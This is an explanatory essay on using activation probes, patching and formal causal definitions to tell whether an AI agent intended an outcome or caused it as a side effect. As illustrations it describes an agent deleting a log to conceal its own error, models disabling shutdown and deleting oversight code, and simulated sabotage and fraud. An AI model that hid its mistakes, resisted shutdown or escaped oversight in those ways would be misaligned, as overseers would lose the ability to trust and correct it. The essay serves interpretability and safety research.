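# Testing whether a neural network intends an outcome by changing the consequence it predicts

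## Intended results, side effects and what can be changed inside a network

An AI agent is a program in which a neural network, usually a language model, chooses actions such as running a command, sending a message or editing a file. An outcome is any state of the world that an action can bring about, and most actions have several. An intended outcome is part of the reason the agent chose the action over an alternative. A side effect is an outcome that the action causes but that played no part in the choice, even if the agent foresaw it. Someone who watches only the action cannot tell which outcomes were intended. But a network that weighs outcomes before it acts must internally estimate what each action would lead to. Researchers call this estimate a predicted consequence, and they can try to change it while the network runs and see whether the action changes too.

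Suppose an agent is looking after a company's database overnight, and the server's disk is nearly full. Earlier, the agent ran an update twice by mistake and damaged some customer records. The only trace of this is in a very large log file. The agent deletes the file, which both frees disk space and removes the record of its mistake.

The company's response should depend on why the agent deleted the file, even though the command is the same either way. If the agent was clumsily trying to free disk space, a rule that someone must approve deletions will probably fix the problem. If it wanted the record gone, the rule blocks one method but leaves the agent's reason in place, so next time it might overwrite the file or leave the error out of its morning report. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post on investigating bad actions by AI models, draws the same contrast for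 a model that deletes the code meant to oversee it. A simple filter on destructive commands is enough if the model was confusedly trying to make the system faster. If it meant to escape oversight, it would get round the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive measures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from simulated cases of sabotage and fraud, namely that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and goes ahead.

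The Alignment Forum post lists ten worrying behaviours that looked more benign on closer study. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. This looked like self-preservation, but the behaviour disappeared once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths. The ten examples were chosen to make a point, so the list is little evidence of how often bad actions are innocent, but it does show that an action alone is weak evidence of what a model intended.

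Asking the agent what it expected does not settle the question either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested often went ahead with an action in simulations where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people.

If the agent deleted the log to get rid of the record, it should be less inclined to delete it once its network no longer predicts that deletion gets rid of the record, for example because it predicts that a backup copy will survive. If the agent deleted the log to free disk space, the surviving backup should make little difference, and removing the predicted gain in disk space should stop the deletion. The test has to change the network's prediction, because a backup that the network has no information about cannot affect its choice.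 *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines intention using the opposite change, in which the alternative action is also guaranteed to bring about the outcome.

An engineer could change the prediction by telling the agent about a backup. But mentioning a backup also suggests that somebody cares about the logs, and the agent may respond to that instead. An edit inside the network might be narrower, if the engineer can find the right thing to edit.

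### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The numbers at a given layer and token are called activations. For example, a tiny network might keep three numbers per token and process the text "delete the log". At the token "log", the list starts as (1, 0, 0), where the 1 stands for "a file". The first layer adds information from "delete", and the list becomes (1, 2, 0). The second layer computes the result of deleting a file, and the list becomes (1, 2, 3), where the 3 stands for "the file will be gone". Real lists are far longer. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a model with 2,880 numbers per token. In real networks, a concept usually corresponds to a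 pattern across many numbers, which researchers call a direction. After the last layer, the network converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. An agent's command is a string of these tokens, so "the action changed" means that the probability of one command fell and that of another rose.

In the tiny network no layer replaced the list. The first layer added (0, 2, 0) to it and the second added (0, 0, 3). Standard language models work this way too, and the running total at each token is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the update as

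h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output,

where attention brings in information from other tokens and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms what is already at this one. One consequence matters a great deal for the test. The 2 that the first layer wrote is still there after the second layer, whether or not any later layer has a use for it. It stays until some layer writes a −2 over it.

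A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from activations. To build one for the log-file case, a researcher would record the activations from several hundred runs in which the agent is about to issue a command, label each run by whether the file would be gone afterwards, and fit a weight for each number in the activations. For the tiny network, the fit might give the weights (0, 0, 1) and a threshold of 1.5. The list (1, 2, 3) then scores 3, so the probe outputs "gone". With thousands of numbers and only a few hundred examples, a probe can also score well by fitting coincidences in the data, so Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how well the same kind of probe does on random labels.

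Activation patching goes further by changing the network's activations. The researcher runs the network on one input (the donor run) and saves some activations, then runs it on a second input (the recipient run), swapping in the saved activations at the same place before the network finishes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method with two landmarks. The network answers "Paris" when completing a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, and "Rome" for the Colosseum. When the researcher copies the layer-20 activations at the token "Tower" into the Colosseum run, the network answers "Paris". Those activations therefore contained information that distinguishes the two cities, in a form that later layers could use. For the log file, the donor run might be one in which the agent has read that a second server keeps a copy of the log, and the recipient run might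 be the original night. But a patch carries over every difference between the runs in the copied activations, not only the prediction the researcher had in mind.

In steering, the researcher works out a direction beforehand and adds it to the activations at a chosen strength, so the edit itself needs no donor run. A common way to find the direction is to average the activations over runs in which the file will be gone and subtract the average over runs in which it will survive. In the tiny network that might be (1, 2, 3) minus (1, 2, 0), which gives (0, 0, 3). Added at strength −1, this direction turns (1, 2, 3) into (1, 2, 0), and the network continues as though the deletion will leave the file in place. At strength −10 the list becomes (1, 2, −27), which no ordinary input would produce, so the effect on later layers is unpredictable.

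### Readable, used, aimed at

Suppose a probe detects the network's prediction that the log will be gone just before the agent issues its command. The network may have computed that prediction as a by-product of processing the word "delete". The residual stream would still carry it, and the probe could read it, even if nothing later in the network depended on it.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, compared where information can be read inside a network with where changing it has an effect. They generated 28 dialogues in which characters at four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, plan a study together without stating their credentials. They then used a probe to look for the partner's expertise in the 80 layers of the language model Llama-3.3-70B. The probe worked best at layer 8, with an accuracy of 0.79, where guessing would give 0.25. Next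 they took pairs of dialogues that differed only in one participant's expertise, added the difference in activations at a chosen layer, and measured how much of it reached the last layer, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (all of it). Layer 8 was close to the worst place to intervene, with a result of 0.01. The result was 0.86 from layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40 onwards, although by then the probe could barely read the partner's expertise.

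These results come from one model and a small set of dialogues that it wrote. The measure of what "got through" is a probe's reading at the last layer, not the model's own words. But the likely next tokens showed the same pattern. Late patches changed about one in three of the top five, and patches at layer 8 changed almost none.

Even a single probe can mix information that the network uses with information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into many features and ranked them twice, by how much a probe relied on each and by how strongly each affected the model's true-or-false answer. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the answer flipped the answer substantially more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

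Showing that the network uses the prediction requires changing the prediction and seeing the deletion become more or less likely. If the deletion stays just as likely, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the prediction. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may hold the same information in several places, so that removing one copy changes nothing. Okcu and colleagues ran into a similar problem with an agent that moves around a small grid. They could read from its activations how settled its choice of move was, but editing those activations gave them little control over the move. They conclude that those edits failed, and leave open whether the network used the information.

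A successful edit still doesn't show that the agent deleted the log in order to erase the record. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance, meaning that changing a component changes the behaviour, from causal role, meaning what the component does. In their example, briefly silencing a brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's song at once, but after the region is permanently destroyed, the song eventually recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so that experiment alone made the region look more essential to singing than it was.

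The log-file agent offers several ways for a prediction to matter without being the point of the action:

- The predicted loss of the record may count *against* deletion. The agent needs disk space, the loss of the log holds it back somewhat, and it deletes anyway. Edit the prediction so that the record survives, and deletion becomes more likely. The prediction was used, but as a cost.
- The pattern for "the file will be gone" may directly raise the probability of the word "delete", simply because the two so often appeared together in training. An edit to the pattern then pushes on the answer without the network weighing any outcome.
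- The same pattern may stand for both "the record will be gone" and "the space will be free", since deleting a file nearly always does both. An edit meant for the record then removes the predicted disk space as well, and an agent that only wanted space stops deleting.

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to state in advance what the component is supposed to do and predict what should change and what should stay the same. If the agent deleted the log to erase the record, editing the network to predict that a copy will survive should make deletion less likely, but the network should still predict that deletion frees disk space. If the disk also holds a large file with nothing embarrassing in it, the agent should be about as likely to delete that file after the same edit as before.

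The three findings therefore differ in strength. An agent that aims at an outcome must use its prediction of that outcome, meaning that the prediction influences what the agent does. If the agent uses the prediction, the information must be somewhere in the network, though a given probe may not find it, as the later layers in Okamoto and Sarti's experiment show. But a network can contain information without using it, and an agent can use a prediction without aiming at the predicted outcome, so even a very accurate probe is compatible with either account of the log file.

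### Predictions, present states and plans

The researcher must first be sure that they are studying a predicted consequence. Two related kinds of information are easily mistaken for one.

One thing that can be changed is the network's representation of the present, such as that the disk is nearly full, that the log exists, or that the log contains the error. Okcu and colleagues asked their grid agent whether the cell on a given side was a wall, which concerns the present, and whether a move in that direction would hit a wall, which concerns the consequence of an action. On an open grid the two answers match, but for most agents they can differ, because a prediction also depends on how the network represents the way the action works. Editing the represented present can lead a network to compute a different future. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih,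 Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained language models to track a state through a series of moves, then altered the stored state without changing the visible text. The models mostly applied the next move to the altered state. For the log file, this kind of edit would be imprecise. If the network represents the disk as half empty, the agent has less reason to delete the log, but it also has less reason to save space in any other way, and it may reasonably drop the whole task.

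The other is a plan, the network's representation of its own next moves, such as deleting the log and then restarting the job. In ordinary data, the plan to delete the file and the prediction that it will be gone occur together nearly every time, so a probe trained to find the prediction may well have found the plan. Editing a plan changes the action almost by definition, and the change doesn't show what the action was for. The timing of the edit also matters. In Okcu and colleagues' grid, the agent's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its written reasoning, so activations from the second half contain the decision along with whatever led to it.

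Distinguishing a network's plan from its prediction requires runs in which the two differ. For example, the agent might plan to delete a file that the system will immediately restore, or plan to do nothing while a scheduled clean-up removes the file. In both cases, a probe for the predicted consequence should track whether the file will still exist. It should also work for actions the agent doesn't take, since the choice between deleting the log and moving it to another disk depends on what the network predicts for each.

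## When an action depends on an outcome: the formal test

Even if a researcher knows what the log-file agent predicts for every option it has, they still need a rule for deciding which of those outcomes the agent acted to bring about. Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intended an outcome its action causes if some alternative action would have been just as good for the agent, had that alternative been certain to cause the outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants because watering makes them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them.

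The paper's standard example of a side effect is an insurance fraud. Bob burns down his garage to collect the payout, and the fire destroys a neighbour's car, as Bob knew it would. The paper gives no figures, but the reasoning is easier to check with some. Suppose Bob values the payout at 100 and the effort and risk of setting the fire at −10, and doesn't care about the car either way.

| What happens whatever Bob does | Worth of burning | Worth of not burning |
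|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 0 |
| He gets the payout | 90 | 100 |
| The car is destroyed | 90 | 0 |

Guaranteeing either outcome doesn't change the value of burning the garage, because the fire causes both anyway. Only the value of leaving the garage alone can change. With the payout guaranteed, leaving the garage alone is worth 100 and burning it is worth 90, so Bob wouldn't light the fire. The payout was therefore part of his reason. With the car's destruction guaranteed, burning is worth 90 and leaving the garage alone is worth 0, so he would still light the fire. The car's destruction was therefore a side effect.

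If Bob values losing the car at −20, burning is worth 70. If the car is lost whatever he does, the alternative is worth −20, so burning is further ahead than before. An outcome that counts against an action therefore fails the test, even if the agent clearly foresaw it. Legal definitions of intent sometimes include indirect intent, which Ward and colleagues leave out of theirs. Under indirect intent, someone who bombs a plane for the insurance also intends the deaths. So an agent may still deserve blame for an outcome that this test classes as a side effect.

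Means count as intended as well as ends. In another of the paper's examples, a robot fetching coffee must get beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 and each of the three steps subtracts 1, so the full plan is worth 7. A plan that skips getting the beans normally produces no coffee and is worth −2. If the beans were certain to be there, that plan would be worth 8, more than the full plan, so the robot intended to get the beans. By the same calculation, the robot can intend to stay switched on until the coffee is made, even if it places no value on its own survival.

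### Several reasons at once

The simple rule fails when an agent has more than one reason for acting. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. None of these reasons alone would make the donation worth the money to her. Donating also puts her on the mailing list for the charity's newsletter, which she doesn't care about.

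If each of the three benefits is worth 8 and the donation costs 10, donating is worth 24 − 10 = 14. If the donor were certain to get one of the benefits anyway, not donating would be worth 8, which is less than 14, so she would still donate. By the simple rule, she intended none of the three, which can't be right. If she were certain to get two of them, not donating would be worth 16 and she would keep her money, since the remaining benefit is worth 8 and costs 10.

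The second version of the rule therefore applies to sets of outcomes. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set where guaranteeing every outcome makes the alternative at least as good as the action, but guaranteeing only some of them does not. Any two of the donor's three benefits form such a set. Each benefit belongs to at least one pair, so she intended all three.

The requirement that no smaller part of a set is enough, known as minimality, excludes the newsletter. Two benefits plus the newsletter are also worth 16, but the two benefits are worth 16 without it. One benefit plus the newsletter is worth only 8. No minimal set contains the newsletter, so it is a side effect.

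A researcher who guaranteed one benefit at a time, and recorded only whether the donor gave, would see her give every time and might conclude that none of the benefits mattered. To find her reasons, the researcher has to guarantee several benefits at once or measure something more detailed than whether she gives. Guaranteeing one benefit cuts donating's lead from 14 to 6. In a network, a cut like that might appear as a lower probability of the action, even if the action remains the most likely one.

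But a small drop in probability can show that the agent valued an outcome without showing that it intended that outcome under this definition. Suppose seeing the car burn would give Bob a little pleasure, worth 5. Setting the fire is now worth 95, and guaranteeing the car's destruction cuts its lead over not setting it from 95 to 90. Yet guaranteeing the payout alone is enough to stop him (100 against 95), so the payout is a minimal set by itself and the car's destruction is still a side effect. If the pleasure were worth 15, the fire would be worth 105, guaranteeing the payout alone would no longer stop him, and both outcomes would count as intended. The threshold is 10, the value Bob loses by setting the fire. Above that, he would have burned the garage just to see the car destroyed.

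The number of sets also grows quickly. Three outcomes form 7 sets, and ten form 1,023. Ward and colleagues accept that checking them all is infeasible in practice.

### Outcomes that depend on luck

Many actions make an outcome possible without guaranteeing it. Ward and colleagues imagine a robotic surgeon operating on a patient who will probably die even with the operation and will certainly die without it. Suppose survival is worth 100, operating subtracts 1, and the operation works in one case out of ten. Operating is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9 on average, and not operating is worth 0.

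If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. The patient was already certain to die without surgery, so guaranteeing that death leaves the value of not operating at 0 and doesn't change the surgeon's choice. If the patient lives, the surgeon intended the survival. If the patient were guaranteed to survive without surgery in the one case out of ten where the operation would have worked, the value of not operating would rise to 10. That is more than the 9 for operating, so the surgeon would choose not to operate.

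The third version of the rule allows for this by fixing an outcome only in particular circumstances, called settings, and by requiring the collection of settings to be minimal as well. This prevents lucky outcomes from counting as intentionally caused. In the paper's example, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal never arrives and the submarine happens to choose the minefield anyway, the spy wanted that outcome but did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever the spy sent.

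### The rule in symbols

Ward and colleagues state the rule exactly using a structural causal influence model, M = (G, F, P). The model consists of a diagram of how a decision affects the world and the underlying equations and probabilities.

- G is the diagram. It contains the decision D, chance variables X for things that may happen, and utility variables U, which are numbers for how well things go for the agent. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Every variable also has a hidden input, E, which stands for whatever the diagram leaves to chance.
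- F is the set of equations, one for each variable except the decision.
- P gives the probabilities of the hidden inputs.

For Bob, D is 1 if he burns the garage and 0 if he doesn't. The payout I and the car's destruction C both equal D, and U = 100 × I − 10 × D. C doesn't appear in U because Bob doesn't care about the car.

A setting, e, gives a value to every hidden input. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing D from whatever the agent can observe. Once the setting and the policy are known, so is everything else. An agent that follows π intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in setting e if there is a set of variables Y containing O, and an alternative policy π′, such that

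EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y held at Y(π) in W).

EU is expected utility, the average of U over all settings, weighted by probability. Y(π) is the set of values that the variables in Y would take under π. For each variable in Y, W lists the settings in which that variable is held at its value under π, and for O the list must include e. In all other settings the variable follows its ordinary equation. The left side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy, and the right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in question were the same as under π. Minimality means that removing a variable from Y, or a setting from W, breaks the inequality. For the payout, Y contains only I, the left side is 90 and the right side is 100.

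The whole model describes the world as the agent believes it to be. If Bob's insurance lapsed last week and he doesn't know it, he still burned the garage for the payout.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome it believes it cannot influence, and that an intended outcome must lie on a chain of arrows from the decision to the agent's utility. The payout lies on the chain D → I → U, but no arrow leads from C to U, so the car cannot be intended. This formalizes the earlier point that an agent which aims at an outcome must use its prediction of that outcome. A chain is not enough to establish intention, because in any diagram that contains one, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the outcome intended, but other choices may not.

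### An earlier definition and where it differs

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) had already proposed testing intent by fixing sets of outcomes. It uses sets because of cases like that of Louis, who plants a bomb that kills two people and values both deaths equally. If only one death were guaranteed, he would still have a reason to plant the bomb.

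In their definition, an agent intends to *affect* a variable if the variable passes a test much like the one above, with minimal sets but without settings. The agent intends to *bring about* a particular value of that variable if it also believes the value is possible after its action and no other possible value would be better for the agent.

Ward and colleagues build on the first step and reject the second. The two definitions give different results for a video recommender that gains utility when a user watches. Suppose it shows addictive videos, and a user who stays awake watches for an hour, which is worth 1. If it showed dull videos instead, a user who was awake would leave at once. One evening in ten the user falls asleep with the app running, which is worth 10, and the choice of videos doesn't affect how likely this is. The addictive videos are worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 on average,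 and the dull ones are worth 0.1 × 10 = 1.

Under the older definition, the recommender intends to affect the watching time. The best possible value is a night of unattended playback, so the recommender intends to bring that about, and not the hour of actual watching. The newer definition gives the opposite answer. Fixing the watching time in the settings where the user stays awake raises the dull videos to 1.9, level with the addictive ones. Fixing it in the settings where the user falls asleep adds nothing, so minimality removes those settings. The newer answer is surely better, since the recommender can't have chosen a video for the sake of something that no video affects.

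Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that their definition works best when actions have near-certain results. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot, but they think it would be odd to say that the person intends to. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a person who buys the ticket for the prize and wins did intend to win, because an intended result has to be foreseeable but need not be likely. That seems the right choice for judging an AI agent, because an attempt to escape oversight should count as one even if its chance of success is one in fifty.

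Both definitions compare the action with an alternative, and the result can depend on which alternative is used. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man takes a job that pays $1,000, which is worth 5 to him, and impresses his girlfriend, which is worth 3. Another job pays the same and would please his parents instead, which is worth 2. Having to work subtracts 1, so the chosen job is worth 7, the other job 6 and unemployment 0. Compared with unemployment, he intends both the money and the good impression, because staying at home would be at least as good as the job only if he were guaranteed both, which are worth 8 together. Compared with the other job, he intends only the impression. Guaranteeing it raises the other job's value to 9, while guaranteeing the money makes no difference because he would earn it in either job.

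A claim about what an agent intended is incomplete unless it specifies the alternative action. In the log file example, freeing disk space can be the reason for deleting the log rather than deleting nothing, but not for deleting the log rather than another file of the same size, because both deletions free the same amount of space.

The minimality requirement can also exclude an outcome that the agent would have acted for. Suppose a student values good grades at 10 and the job they lead to at 10, and the effort of studying lowers the total by 1, so studying is worth 19. If the good grades were certain, the job would follow from them, and not studying would be worth 20. The grades are therefore a minimal set by themselves, and the job is left out even though the student would have studied for the job alone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a separate variable for the satisfaction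 that grades bring, which lets them guarantee the satisfaction and the job without the grades. The newer definition has the same minimality requirement and needs the same fix. Guaranteeing one outcome also guarantees whatever follows from it, so the result depends on which outcomes the researcher lists separately. The problem is worse when outcomes are hard to separate, such as hitting someone with a trolley and killing them.

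### Reading intent from behaviour

The definition so far refers to the agent's beliefs and utilities, which nobody can simply look up in a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a version that mentions only behaviour. They describe an agent by a function, Γ, that takes a model of the world, including any change a researcher has made to it, and returns the policy the agent would follow there. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if fixing it, as part of a minimal set, changes the policy:

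Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y held at Y(π) in W).

They tried this version on a game-playing agent and on GPT-4, changing the game in one case and the prompt in the other.

The behavioural and subjective definitions provably agree if the agent meets two conditions. First, it must be robustly optimal, meaning that it follows a best policy both in the world as it is and after every possible change to that world. Second, it must choose π over an alternative only when π is strictly better.

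The proof relies on the fact that fixing outcomes at the values π would produce does not change what π is worth, as the column of 90s in Bob's table shows. Suppose the agent drops π for π′ once those outcomes are fixed. An optimal agent would not move to something worse, so π′ must now be at least as good as π, which is the inequality in the subjective definition. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds. If π′ is now strictly better, an optimal agent must abandon π. If the two are equal, an optimal agent could choose either, and the second condition makes it switch. Without that condition, the behavioural test can miss an intention. If the fire cost Bob nothing, a guaranteed payout would make both options worth 100. If he stuck to his plan in a tie, he would burn the garage anyway, and an observer would wrongly conclude that he never did it for the money.

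This theorem is the strongest support for the popular position that an observer can tell what an agent intends from its behaviour alone. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe research on the goals of AI systems as largely behavioural. The usual justification is that attributing an intention is legitimate wherever it helps to explain and predict what a system does. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) goes further and classes the definition from Ward and his co-authors as behavioural rather than mentalistic. That label fits only the second version of the definition. The first version is about what the agent believes and values, and the two are equivalent only under the theorem's conditions.

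Still, there are good reasons to hold this position. If an agent responded to every possible change exactly as something acting for the payout would, it is hard to see what examining its internals could add. A behavioural test also works on systems whose internals outsiders can't access.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that performs close to optimally across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof recovers this model from the agent's behaviour by mixing different changes in varying proportions, finding the proportions at which the agent's best choice flips, and calculating the model's probabilities from those points. Ward and colleagues cite this result in support of their theorem.

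But it supports them less than it seems to. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not influence its utility through the environment. Labelling an image is a typical case, since the label doesn't alter the picture. But an intended outcome has to lie on a causal chain from the decision to the utility, which this assumption rules out. So their theorem, as proved, covers no task in which an agent could intend an outcome. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a follow-up, also warns of circularity, since assuming that an agent adapts well to interventions amounts to assuming that it already has a causal model.

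Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A tennis player may aim to win, or to win by a certain margin, and they see no general way to distinguish such goals using either behaviour or a network's internals. The definitions above avoid part of this problem because they involve only one named outcome and one named alternative, not a full description of the agent's goal. Part of the problem remains, because guaranteeing a win and guaranteeing a win by two sets are different changes, and a researcher who tries only one will not learn which of them mattered.

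### Where real networks break the conditions

The theorem assumes an agent that is optimal after every change. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close enough because it adapts to a wide range of prompts, but they say it is unclear how far language models fit the assumption.

Evidence suggests that language models did not closely fit the theorem's assumption of optimality. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measured how fully models use their abilities. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using a noisy measuring tool as many times as needed. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height as a separate task, then used the result to calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build. A score of 1 meant full use of its abilities and 0 meant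 random choice. Most models fell short of 1, often because they took too few measurements. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the shortfall is out of date. Better models would not remove the difficulty for the theorem, because no finite set of tests can establish that an agent is optimal after every change.

The second condition, that the agent switches only for a gain, has also failed in a direct test. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through small grids to a goal square. Some grids had a door that needed a key, and the agent got the key and opened the door every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the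 key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

Adding a useless key changes what this agent does but not what it can gain. Under a behavioural test, that change would count as evidence of intent. This may be correct, and the agent may in some sense want keys. Or the key's symbol on the map may make a move towards it more likely because keys so often meant progress in the games described in the training data, without the network weighing any outcome. Arghal and colleagues suspect an association of this kind. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in these runs, so more runs of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

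The theorem's conditions also exclude agents with mistaken beliefs, because an agent with a wrong picture of the world will not act optimally in the real one. Arghal and colleagues used a probe to reconstruct the agent's map of the grid from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches are probably luck, since the reconstructed maps were blurry and a wrong move can fit a wrong map by chance. If some do reflect the agent's beliefs, an observer who judges the agent against the real grid will sometimes conclude that it has no goal when it is pursuing one with a mistaken map.

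Even when an agent is well-informed and optimal, its past behaviour may not show what it will do under new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI could have either of two models of how treatment, blood pressure and recovery are related. Both models imply a 40% chance of a good result from the first treatment and 60% from the second, and they agree on every observation anyone could make of ordinary patients. The AI therefore chooses the second treatment whichever model it has. If the patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level, the chances become 20% and 80% in one model, and the AI still chooses the second treatment. In the other model they become 80% and 40%, and it switches to the first.

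A behavioural test could settle this example: the researcher could give patients the drug and watch what happens. The theorem is also about behaviour under interventions. But the test requires the AI to believe in the drug and work out what follows from it. Like the log-file agent told about a backup, the AI may also respond merely to the mention of the drug.

The subjective definition doesn't have this weakness. Its inequality is about what the agent expects from two policies, not how the agent would behave after every change to the world. To apply it directly, a researcher can leave the world alone and change the expectation. The change that matches the formula is a *guarantee edit*, which alters the network's activations so that it predicts the outcome will also occur under the alternative action. In the log file example, the network would predict that the record of the mistake will disappear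 even if the agent deletes nothing. The edit adds no text to what the agent reads, so the agent has no new wording to react to.

An internal edit still requires assuming that the agent chooses in line with its predictions, at least between these two actions on this occasion, and that the edit changes the right prediction and little else. These assumptions are weaker than assuming that the agent acts optimally after every possible change, and a researcher can test them. They may be hard to satisfy. When Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal stood on a different square, the chosen move changed only if they patched every layer at once, at particular tokens.

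The researcher can also use a *removal edit*, which makes the network predict that the chosen action will not produce the outcome. When the values of the outcomes add together, the two edits are interchangeable. Guaranteeing the charity donor one benefit raises the value of not donating from 0 to 8, against 14 for donating. Removing that benefit from donating lowers its value to 6, against 0 for not donating. Donating leads by 6 in both cases. The edits can give different results when one outcome has value only in combination with another. If the coffee robot predicts that its trip will produce no beans, its full plan is worth −3 and doing nothing is worth 0, so it stays where it is. If it predicts that the beans will be there regardless, doing nothing is still worth 0, because the beans have no value to the robot unless it makes the coffee. The full plan is still worth 7, so the robot chooses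 it.

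## Which part of the prediction to change: lessons from animal experiments

Psychologists also had to decide what to change when they tested whether animals act for the sake of an outcome. A hungry rat that gets food by pressing a lever may press because it expects the food. It may also press without anticipating anything, because earlier food strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if the animal does it because of the outcome it expects, and a habit if a cue triggers it regardless of the outcome's current value to the animal.

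### Making the outcome worthless

Outcome devaluation is the usual way to tell the two apart. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, describe an early version by Adams, which had three stages:

1. Rats learned to press a lever for food.
2. The experimenter paired the same food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats had an aversion to it.
3. The rats went back to the lever, and pressing it now produced no food at all.

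Rats that had stopped training soon after learning the task pressed less, while rats that had trained far longer kept pressing even though they no longer had any use for the food.

The last stage must be run without food, because if pressing still produced it, a rat could learn from one unpleasant mouthful that pressing now had a bad result, and stop for that reason. Without food, a rat that presses less must have combined two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is sickening. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) gives the logic as two conditions: the animal must know that the action produces the outcome, and it must judge the outcome by its present needs when deciding whether to act.

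Tests of a language-model agent need the same precaution, because the agent usually reads the result of each command before it chooses the next. A researcher who edits a prediction should therefore record the agent's first choice, before any results come back, since later choices may depend on those results.

Illness or a full stomach might also make an animal sluggish. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a common design that controls for this. The animal learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar water, and the experimenter devalues only one of the rewards. Sluggishness would reduce both actions, so it can't explain a drop in only the action that earns the devalued reward.

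### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Devaluation alone can make a cue-driven action look goal-directed. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a stricter standard from their earlier paper on the intentionality of animal action. They count an animal's action as intentional only if experiments show that it comes from both a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action will produce it.

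One of their examples is a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because the signal had always come before food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The pecking died out because the signal no longer predicted food. Once the bird stopped pecking, the signal predicted food again, and the pecking came back. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

Allen and Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might still believe that its approach produces food, because food still arrives some of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the food arrived only when the bird held back, and that this food restarted the pecking. A belief that pecking produces food can't explain this effect.

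The pigeon was responding to what the signal predicted, apparently without regard to what pecking did. Smith and Graybiel note that this kind of learning usually depends on the value of the food but not on whether the action produces it. So if the food had made the pigeon ill, it would probably have pecked less and passed a devaluation test. Such signals also influence lever pressing. *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994) describes how cues that an animal associates with an outcome affect its motivation to act.

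Psychologists therefore require a goal-directed action to be sensitive both to the outcome's value and to whether the action still affects whether the outcome occurs. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, which follows Dickinson and Balleine, defines goal-directed action as the combination of these two kinds of information.

The usual test of the second criterion is contingency degradation, in which the outcome becomes just as likely without the action. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, the experimenters divided each session into one-second periods. In each period, a rat had a 1-in-20 chance of getting the same kind of pellet whether or not it pressed the lever.

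Free food can also reduce pressing by filling the animal up. To control for this, the marmoset experiment in *Controlling one's world* included sessions in which the free juice was a different kind from the one the animal was working for. The free juice should have been just as filling, but the animal still had to act to get the juice it was working for.

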